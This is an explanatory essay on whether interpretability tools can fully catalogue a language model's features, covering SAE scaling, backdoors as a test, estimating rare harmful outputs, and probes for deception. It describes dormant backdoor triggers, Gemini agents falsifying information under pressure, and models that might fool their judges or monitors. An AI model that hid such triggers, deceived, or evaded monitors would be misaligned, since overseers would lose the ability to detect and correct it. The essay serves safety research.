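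The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention module later finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. But the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the explanation of this task leaves out 32. Gao and colleagues also found that some but not all of the units they had interpreted kept a single meaning across the whole training distribution.

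Researchers used their explanation of another circuit to correctly predict an error. To detect whether a list is inside another list, the model marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over the text so far. If this explanation is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model miss the outer bracket. Long lists do cause this error, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

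Setting more of a model's weights to zero makes its predictions worse if the total number of weights stays the same. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They describe these sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think the models are unlikely ever to match the most capable AI systems. As a possible workaround, they have begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with small networks that translate between the two, so that the sparse model might explain the ordinary one. The results are preliminary.

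Explaining 20 tasks is still very different from cataloguing a model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many individual weights have a short description that holds across the whole training distribution. They set one weight to zero at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote rules to identify those places. A rule passed only if switching the weight on just where the rule applied restored at least 75% of the weight's effect, and switching it on just where the rule didn't apply restored at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applied would restore the full effect.

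The table gives the share of non-zero weights, from a sample, whose rules passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, across ten more samples of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

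Sparse training helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed the strictest test. The results also depend heavily on the test used. Pythia-70m's share falls from 12% on the easiest test to 0.4% on the hardest. They depend on which weights are counted, too. About 99% of the weights in OpenAI's sparse model are zero, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that these are trivially interpretable because they do nothing. Including them would raise the share of explained weights to about 99%, even though 85% of the weights that can affect the output would still have no reliable description. A rule that passes identifies when a weight matters, but not how it contributes to the computation.

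## Does the number of features level off as dictionaries grow?

If a layer has a fixed set of features, larger dictionaries should eventually stop turning up new ones. Such a plateau would be good evidence that the list was complete. Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet shows no sign of a plateau, and later experiments suggest that counting dictionary entries may be a poor way to look for one.

### Three dictionaries for one layer

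For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token. The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

| Entries | Dead entries | Live entries | Entries for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2 |
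| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. This doesn't mean the layer was running out of features. The researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead entries. They also counted an entry as dead if it didn't activate in a sample of 10 million tokens, so an entry that activates once in 100 million tokens would look dead 90% of the time.

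The researchers also found direct evidence of missing features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many areas, but they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. To check whether a concept had a feature, they gave the model a short prompt that named the concept and took the five most active features. Claude then described those features, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

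They applied the idea more systematically to chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Whether a concept had its own entry depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training data. In each dictionary, the chance that a concept had an entry passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live entries, which for the largest dictionary is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled the frequencies by the number of live entries, the results for the three dictionaries fell on roughly the same curve. This suggests that a dictionary with ten times as many live entries should include concepts about ten times rarer, with no slowdown over the range they tested.

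By this rule, finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take around a billion live entries. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the training data would have to grow in proportion. The researchers thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, even in the one layer they studied. They believed that finding all the features in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet had. They called this untenable and said the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

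### What 34 million entries might cover

Features that are each active only rarely form a long tail, and a simple model shows how much of it a large dictionary could miss. Suppose a model has a billion concepts and that frequency falls as one over rank, so the second most common concept appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. This pattern, Zipf's law, holds roughly for words. Suppose also that a dictionary with n entries contains exactly the n most common concepts. Its share of all occurrences is then

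(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000,000).

The sum up to 1/n is approximately ln n + 0.58. For n = 34 million, the share is 17.9 / 21.3, or 84%.

| Entries | Share of occurrences covered | Share of concepts covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 68% | 0.1% |
| 12 million | 79% | 1.2% |
| 34 million | 84% | 3.4% |
| 119 million | 90% | 12% |
| 808 million | 99% | 81% |

Nobody knows whether Claude 3 Sonnet has a billion concepts or whether their frequencies follow this law, which Anthropic's researchers mention only as a speculative explanation of their curve. But the table shows how a catalogue can look nearly finished when it contains only a small fraction of the concepts. Making the catalogue ten times larger adds only about 11 percentage points to the occurrences covered, so progress seems to slow down long before most concepts have an entry. Enumerative safety needs every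 feature, so the last column matters more for that purpose.

### More entries without more features

The eleven entries for San Francisco illustrate another difficulty, called feature splitting, in which a broad entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower entries in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues saw this with base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their 512-entry dictionary had one entry for base64 text, and their 4,096-entry dictionary had three. One responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Their 16,384-entry dictionary had many more entries for base64.

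Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is a true set of features, which a dictionary of unlimited size would contain. They suggested that these features come in clusters with similar directions, and that a small dictionary covers each cluster with one or two broad entries. If so, the splitting of features in larger dictionaries brings them closer to the true set, and it should eventually stop.

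Splitting can also produce more entries than the network has true features. For example, a network might represent three colours and three shapes separately, using six features. A small dictionary would have an entry for each, and a blue square would activate "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary could have nine entries, one for each combination. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use this example to show how the sparsity penalty can favour combinations over the true features. If "blue" and "square" are directions of length one at right angles, their sum has length √2. Describing the blue square with two entries takes coefficients that add up to 2, but a single "blue square" entry needs a coefficient of only about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the nine combinations because their penalty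 is lower. With ten properties that each have ten values, there would be 100 true features and ten billion possible combinations.

The same pressure causes feature absorption, in which a general entry stays inactive because a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. In the example of "short" and words that start with S, training penalises activating both entries more than activating one. If the direction for "short" already includes the part that means "starts with S", the general entry can stay at zero. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers can detect absorption by training a simple classifier to recognise the general property, then looking for inputs where the classifier detects it but the entry stays inactive. This works when someone already knows which property to test. A person reading the list may find that a label has exceptions that appear only under other labels.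 For example, an entry for fraud might stay inactive on invoice fraud because a separate entry covers it.

An unlimited dictionary wouldn't show how many features there are. As Gao and colleagues noted when they built their GPT-4 dictionary, an SAE could then have one entry for every data point. It would reconstruct each point perfectly from a single entry. The number of entries would level off at the number of data points, and the dictionary would be a copy of the data.

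### Telling new entries from old ones

Leask and colleagues moved entries between SAEs of different sizes to find out what the extra entries in a larger dictionary contain. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 entries, and also used two of Google DeepMind's SAEs for Gemma 2. If adding an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the entry contains information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the reconstruction includes it twice.

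Testing every combination would have taken too long, so Leask and colleagues mostly sorted entries by how closely their directions matched those in the smaller dictionary. Of the 1,536 entries in their second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". They continued the comparison up to 12,288 entries, and each larger dictionary had both new entries and reworked versions of old ones. So the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, but the larger ones added less than the increase in entries would suggest.

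They then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a larger dictionary, treating each direction as if it were an activation. This split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany and famous people. Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

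Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members have no smaller parts. They conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to provide such a set, because small dictionaries leave things out and large ones contain compounds. They recommend choosing the size that suits the task. Their evidence about compounds is weaker than their evidence about omissions, because the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein. They also studied only two fairly small models, with dictionaries far smaller than Anthropic's largest.

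### The same data, a different list

Which features a dictionary contains also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired entries across the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared only if both the encoder and decoder directions matched closely. By this standard, the dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. Dictionaries with about 131,000 entries, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

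Some of the unshared entries were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, although its closest match in the other dictionary was unrelated. This suggests that one training run misses interpretable features that another would find.

The share of entries found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, it was still about 35% of an average dictionary. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals turn up in two separate catches, and the same calculation can be applied to features. If there were a fixed population of features, all equally easy to find, a 42% overlap between two dictionaries of 32,768 entries would imply about 78,000 features. But the nine dictionaries contained about 103,000 entries that appeared only once (9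 × 0.35 × 32,768), so either some features are much harder to find than others, or there is no fixed population to count.

Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, though one would expect it to rise if they were converging on a single list. It did rise with longer training, and it was higher for SAEs with the ordinary sparsity penalty than for Top-k SAEs. Earlier studies of small dictionaries with the ordinary penalty found that more than 90% of entries were shared. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two separately trained one-layer models and found that the typical entry's activity had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Some features therefore seem to be more than accidents of training. Paulo and Belrose nevertheless conclude that a dictionary isn't an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

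Researchers have more recently tried to change the model so that it has a unique list of features. Barez and colleagues explain that training can reliably recover a true dictionary if its directions are close enough to right angles to one another, but that they probably aren't in ordinary language models. In 2026, Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a language model together with its SAE and pushed the dictionary's directions towards right angles. Barez and colleagues say this makes the features recoverable and each activation's description unique. However, the resulting list describes the altered model rather than the original.

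### Error that larger dictionaries may not remove

Although the number of entries shows no sign of levelling off, the reconstruction error might. Researchers describe how it changes with dictionary size using scaling laws, simple formulas fitted to a series of training runs. Gao and colleagues found that the best fit had the form

error ≈ c + aN⁻ᵇ,

where N is the number of entries and a, b and c are positive constants. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but c remains. If the formula holds for larger dictionaries, some of the error will never go away.

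Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what this error consists of. Using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they fitted a linear formula on 150,000 activations to predict an SAE's error from the activation it was reconstructing, then tested the formula on about 97,000 others. It typically predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. A similar formula predicted most of the variation in the error's size. Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

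In the middle layers, the part the formula could not predict stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active entries stayed the same. This part also seems to contain fewer undiscovered features. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts separately, the unpredictable part was harder to reconstruct and yielded entries that were harder to interpret. It still affects the model's predictions about as much as its size suggests, so researchers can't dismiss it as irrelevant noise. If the trend continues, larger dictionaries of the same kind would still leave out something the model uses. Better methods may capture some of it, since Engels and colleagues reduced it by using information from SAEs on earlier parts of the model.

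Even when new entries reduce the error, they may not represent new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies features that form curves or surfaces instead of single directions. The days of the week, for example, can form a circle. An SAE can describe a circle with four entries, but 24 entries, each covering a short arc, lower the training loss further. As dictionaries grow, training might therefore keep assigning entries to a frequently occurring circle instead of to rare features.

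To see when this happens, suppose the feature with rank i appears with a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n entries on one common curved feature reduce its loss to n^−β. The gain from one more entry on the curve is then proportional to n^−(1+β). The gain from finding the next rare feature, after finding D of them, is proportional to D^−(1+α). Training puts each new entry where it helps most, which keeps the two gains about equal, so

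n ∝ D^((1+α)/(1+β)).

If β is smaller than α, n grows faster than D, and almost all the entries eventually go to the curve. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an already large dictionary would need 1,000 times as many entries to find about 160 times as many features. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues with a single curved feature, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

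Real SAEs could behave this way, but it isn't clear that they do. The model assumes that features are at right angles and that each dictionary entry represents only one feature, which Michaud and colleagues admit is false in practice. They also don't know the true values of α and β. When they trained SAEs on shapes whose points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra entries soon stopped helping. If the curved features in language models vary in the same way, the problem may not arise.

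### Does the list have to be unique?

Someone who wants to use a catalogue for safety can reply that it doesn't have to be the only correct one. Two dictionaries could have different entries and each account for everything a layer represents, just as two maps can divide a country into different regions and both leave no gaps. Bricken and colleagues argue that finding the "correct number of features" may matter less than it seems, since a small dictionary can give a summary and a larger one can add detail where needed.

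Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, applied this attitude by judging dictionaries on what people can do with them. They used the task of completing sentences like the one about Alice and Bob, for which researchers already knew which properties of the sentence matter. They built a reference dictionary from those properties and compared SAEs with it, without requiring the SAEs to use the same directions. SAEs often split one concept into many entries, but some SAEs they trained on this task let them edit the relevant properties about as well as the reference dictionary did.

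The reply answers the objection that different training runs give different lists, but it doesn't help with omissions. A list that isn't unique still has to be complete, and Makelov and colleagues could build their reference dictionary only because they knew in advance what to look for. The reply also makes checking harder, because a concept without its own entry may still be present as a combination of entries. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of New York City, which a model could represent by activating "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together. A harmful concept could be represented the same way, and the live entries in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary form about 72 trillion pairs.

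## What does a catalogue miss if the data never trigger it?

An SAE learns from recorded activations, so its dictionary can contain only features that were active while researchers were recording. Suppose a model has a feature with direction f, but the feature's value was zero on every recorded input. Then no recorded activation includes f, so adding an entry for it couldn't reduce the reconstruction error, even in a larger dictionary. This is why feature G stayed hidden in the earlier example.

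A catalogue can also miss features that are rarely active. Anthropic found with Claude 3 Sonnet that a concept has to appear often enough in the data to get its own entry. How often it appears depends on which texts researchers choose.

### One model, two dictionaries

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this choice matters for a feature clearly relevant to safety. Earlier research had identified a "refusal direction" in chat models, the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 entries and were trained on 400 million tokens, one on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots.

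The two SAEs scored almost equally well on a standard measure. When the researchers replaced the model's activations on chat data with each SAE's reconstructions, the chat SAE recovered 96.2% of the loss and the web-text SAE 95.1%. The SAEs differed much more in how well they captured the refusal direction. It took more than 32 entries from the web-text dictionary to approximate that direction better than a single entry from the chat dictionary did.

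The most important entry in the chat dictionary was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The most important entry in the web-text dictionary was often active at the end of the assistant's replies, and the next most important one responded to line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. The web-text entry closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general. Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in web text to get a separate entry.

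They also trained an SAE on chat data using the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. It reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web-text SAE did, even though the web-text SAE was trained on the chat model's activations. These are preliminary results from one small model, with one SAE per dataset, and a wider dictionary might have closed some of the gap.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different kinds of refusal have different directions, although pushing the activations along any of them makes the model refuse more often. A dictionary that reproduces one of these directions could therefore still miss others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* examined SAE entries for Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable, and found that they worked inconsistently on kinds of questions beyond the original ones.

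### Labels that change with the text

A label can be wrong even when the data do activate the unit. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, it responded most to sentences that described historical events and began with a date. In novels, it responded most to sentences about people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone with only one of these datasets could have written a convincing label that didn't fit the other two.

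Two annotators then looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups whose sentences most activated a neuron, but also in 82% of the groups whose sentences lay furthest along a random direction. They both found one in 14% of the groups of randomly chosen sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT represents sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region tend to be neighbours, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction has any meaning in the model. Some patterns do carry over between datasets. In novels, 27% of the tested neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, meaning that the word's frequency steadily rose or fell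 as the neuron's activation increased. In Wikipedia passages, 23% did, but only 7% showed a steady trend in both datasets.

Checking labels on several datasets catches some of these mistakes. Interventions on a direction are a stronger test, but researchers disagree about when the results are misleading. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that interventions on part of an activation can also create illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, countered that the proposed definition of an illusion would also rule out intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the illusions in the experiments to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the interventions.

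### How often could an unseen mechanism fire?

The limit on what testing conversations can show applies to analysing tokens too. If a mechanism fires on a share p of tokens, independently each time, the chance that it never fires in n tokens is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

For a billion tokens, the bound is about three in a billion. At that rate, the mechanism could still fire about 3,000 times in the trillion tokens that a widely used model might process.

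| Tokens analysed without a firing | Example | Firings still possible in a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Test for dead entries in GPT-4's dictionary | 300,000 |
| 400 million | Training data for each Qwen SAE | 7,500 |
| 1 billion | | 3,000 |
| 40 billion | Training data for GPT-4's dictionary | 75 |
| 3 trillion | | 1 |

These figures are too optimistic because tokens in the same document are not independent. If the billion tokens are a million documents of 1,000 tokens each, the bound is three documents in a million. A trillion tokens would then include up to about 3,000 documents that trigger the mechanism, and it could fire on all 3 million tokens in them.

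A sample of n inputs provides almost no information on behaviours rarer than roughly 1/n. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the sample average is then nearly always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. The bound also fails when the inputs change. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a mechanism might never fire on data from earlier years, then fire in almost every conversation once 2032 arrives.

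### Backdoors as a test

Researchers can create a dormant mechanism by training a backdoor into a model, so that the model behaves normally unless the input contains a particular trigger. This makes a good test of a catalogue because the researchers know the right answer. A second team could build the catalogue without knowing the trigger and then say whether the model is safe.

Ordinary data are unlikely to help the second team. If the trigger is five random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it will turn up by chance about once in 3 × 10²³ tokens of random text. The dictionary may still have an entry for the harmful behaviour, but the link from the trigger to that behaviour would be missing, and a safety claim about circuits depends on that link. Putting examples with the trigger into the SAE's training data would make the test much easier, but success would be weak evidence that the method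 can find triggers nobody knows.

### Looking in the weights

A network's weights contain even the mechanisms that the data never trigger, while recorded activations do not. Suppose a layer multiplies one number by 2 and another by 3, then adds the results. If the second number is zero throughout the data, the 3 never affects the layer's outputs, but it is still visible in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) summarises the reasoning for studying weights: if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there.

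In a real network, each mechanism may involve many weights, and each weight may serve many mechanisms. Parameter decomposition, which researchers at Apollo Research and Goodfire have developed since 2025, tries to separate the mechanisms. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposed splitting the weights into components that add up to the original network. Each component should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. This method required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduced both problems and applied the method to slightly larger models.

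Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece uᵢvᵢᵀ responds to one direction in the layer's input, vᵢ, and adds a multiple of another direction, uᵢ, to the layer's output. The remainder, Δ, is whatever the pieces leave out. A separate network estimates each piece's importance for each token. During training, the researchers remove unimportant pieces, fully or partly, and penalise any change in the model's predictions. They choose some combinations of pieces at random and search for others whose removal does as much damage as possible.

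The decomposition has 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 are alive, meaning their average importance is above one millionth. Processing a typical token requires 205 pieces. Keeping only the pieces with some importance for each token raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level the model had reached after 12% of its training. GPT-4's dictionary scored 10% on a similar measure with only one layer replaced, though the two models are too different for a close comparison.

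Parameter decomposition still depends on data, because researchers need text to find out which pieces matter. A backdoor that the text never triggers would have no importance on any token. It would still be somewhere in the decomposition, since the pieces and Δ add up to the original weights, but it might be scattered among the 29,000 pieces that are almost never important, or in Δ. Researchers would know which weights they had not explained, and could try deleting them to see whether a planted backdoor stopped working. Deleting those weights would not disable a backdoor that used ordinary pieces in an unusual combination.

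### Joining local explanations

Elhage and colleagues' objection to studying a model on only a narrow kind of text applies here too. Explaining the model on many inputs separately and combining the results might address it, but Bushnaq and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for each training example that reproduces the model's output on that example, then add a correction so that everything sums to the original weights. The result would be a lookup table, which reveals nothing about how the model handles new inputs.

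To exclude such cases, they require explanations to be compatible. If the pieces in set S₁ explain the output on input x₁, and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂, the two sets together should still work on both:

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂).

If removing unimportant pieces never changes the output, adding them back can't change it either. Researchers could then, in principle, merge explanations of single inputs into explanations of whole behaviours, and eventually of the model. This is why the training searches for combinations of removals that do change the output.

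The current decomposition meets this condition only partly. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 40 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces matter a great deal. Perfect robustness may be too strict a requirement, because a thorough search can exploit tiny amounts of interference that barely matter in normal use. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough.

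Even explanations that fit together perfectly would cover only the inputs that researchers had analysed. To extend them to all inputs, researchers would have to show that no other part of the model becomes important on the rest. Current explanations also describe how strongly parts influence one another on particular inputs, which isn't enough to calculate the model's output on a new input.

### Estimating outputs nobody has seen

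Researchers may not need to list a model's features to estimate how often it produces a harmful output. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a particular token was the model's top prediction for inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion samples to determine the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then tested how well each estimation method could approximate these probabilities using only 65,536 runs.

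One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects the estimate for the change. For example, if one input in a million triggers the output, and the new distribution makes such inputs 10,000 times more likely, one sample in 100 triggers it. Counting each of those samples as 1/10,000 gives the true rate of one in a million.

The other approach extrapolates from activations. Its best version splits each recorded activation into a part along a chosen direction and a remainder, then pairs every part with every remainder. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 recordings. The estimate is the share of them that would lead to the rare output. The method assumes that the parts and remainders vary independently.

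Both approaches beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that trigger the output, which may be infeasible for a well-hidden backdoor. Extrapolation doesn't need such inputs, but ordinary activations may contain no hint of a backdoor that works like a switch.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest outputs, while extrapolation tended to overestimate. Their method breaks a rare event into more common steps, much as a one-in-a-billion chance is the product of nine one-in-ten chances. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation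 could do better because it tended to overestimate.

ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a more ambitious plan. ARC wants to infer the probability of a catastrophe from a model's weights, without needing an example of one. It can already estimate the average output of wide MLPs with random weights more accurately than sampling does, without running them, but it does not yet know how to handle the structure that training creates. It also wants to monitor models while they train, because someone could in theory scramble a network's weights so thoroughly that inspecting them reveals nothing useful.

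All these estimates require a precise definition of the output in question. Wu and Hilton suggest that another model could provide one, for instance by judging whether a piece of code contains bugs. ARC acknowledges in *Competing with sampling* that a model smarter than its judge might find ways to fool it.

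## Do deception and harmful intent correspond to identifiable features?

Deception is the standard example of what a complete list of features should reveal, but people use "deception feature" to mean at least four things. The feature might represent the topic of deception, the recognition that someone else is deceiving, the model's belief that its own statement is false, or the model's intention to mislead.

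Suppose a chatbot has a repair bill showing that a used car was once in a crash. We can distinguish the four through different conversations about the car.

| What happens | Topic | Recognition | Known falsehood | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks what fraud is, and the chatbot explains. | Yes | No | No | No |
| A user shows it an advert saying the car has never crashed, and it warns them. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
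| A user wants a wrong answer for a quiz about the car, and it writes "It has never crashed." | No | No | Yes | No |
| A buyer asks about crashes. To make the sale, it replies only that the car passed its last inspection, which is true. | No | No | No | Yes |
| A buyer asks about crashes. To make the sale, it says there were none. | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A claim that the model never deliberately deceives is about intent. A perfect detector of known falsehoods would flag the harmless quiz answer and miss the misleading reply about the inspection. Any capable model needs to represent the topic of deception and recognise deception in others, so finding those features is weak evidence about whether the model is dangerous. It is also hard to tell the four apart using labels based on the texts that activate an entry, because texts about lying often contain lies.

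### Recognising what other people are doing

One of the most careful tests of recognition looked at users' harmful intent instead of deception. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect from the activations of Gemma 2 9B whether a user was asking for something harmful. They compared SAEs with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that gives an activation vector x the score

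w · x + b,

where the direction w and the number b come from training on labelled examples. A probe therefore needs examples of the property it looks for, while an SAE learns its dictionary without labels.

The researchers trained their classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways and harmless requests that looked harmful. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

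The linear probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those in its training data and 0.999 on the new ones. No single SAE entry could separate even the training prompts. A classifier that used about 20 entries could separate them but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. The team had expected the opposite, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful entries should have less chance to learn accidental patterns. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

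Some of the missing information was in the reconstruction error. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new prompts, but almost the same on familiar ones.

It isn't clear why the SAEs did worse. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts the model uses, or that the SAEs may have missed or distorted the relevant concepts. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment doesn't test whether a dictionary is complete. Marks expects that even an SAE with perfectly clear entries and nothing missing might not produce classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes. Nanda replied that such a large gap still suggests a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of them or because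 the SAEs are poor. Another commenter suggested that an SAE might have correctly found the model's own concept of harm, and that this concept might differ slightly from the one behind the researchers' labels.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar result on other classification tasks. SAEs sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless prompts included questions, so an entry that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts.

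The success of linear probes doesn't show that enumerative safety can work, because a probe can't reveal problems that nobody has thought to look for. The experiment shows that a property can be easy to read from the activations and still have no adequate entry in the dictionary. Marks, who never thought interpretability had to be exhaustive to be useful, agrees that people who saw SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety have good reason to be disappointed.

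*AgentDecept* (2026) provides similar evidence for recognising deception. It used transcripts in which Gemini agents sometimes falsified information under pressure. The researchers ran these transcripts through a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to its activations. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. GLM had not chosen any of the actions, so this is better evidence that one model can recognise another's falsification than that Gemini's own activations would have revealed it.

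A probe with an AUROC that high can still miss many cases. The probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. Suppose the 2% threshold worked equally well on single turns, and one turn in 1,000 contained falsification. In a million turns, the probe would catch 568 of the 1,000 cases and raise about 20,000 false alarms, or about 35 for every case it caught.

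### Probes for a model's own lies

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tried to detect when the model itself is being deceptive. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt their probe at the UK's AI Security Institute for *Did you lie?* (2026). The training data pair factual statements with an instruction to be honest or to deceive. The researchers cut the last five words off each statement and train the probe on the five tokens before the cut. The ending that would make the statement true or false is missing, so the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the activations. It scores a new answer by averaging over the answer's tokens. The alarm threshold is set using ordinary answers, and a separate reproduction for *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used 1,000 of them.

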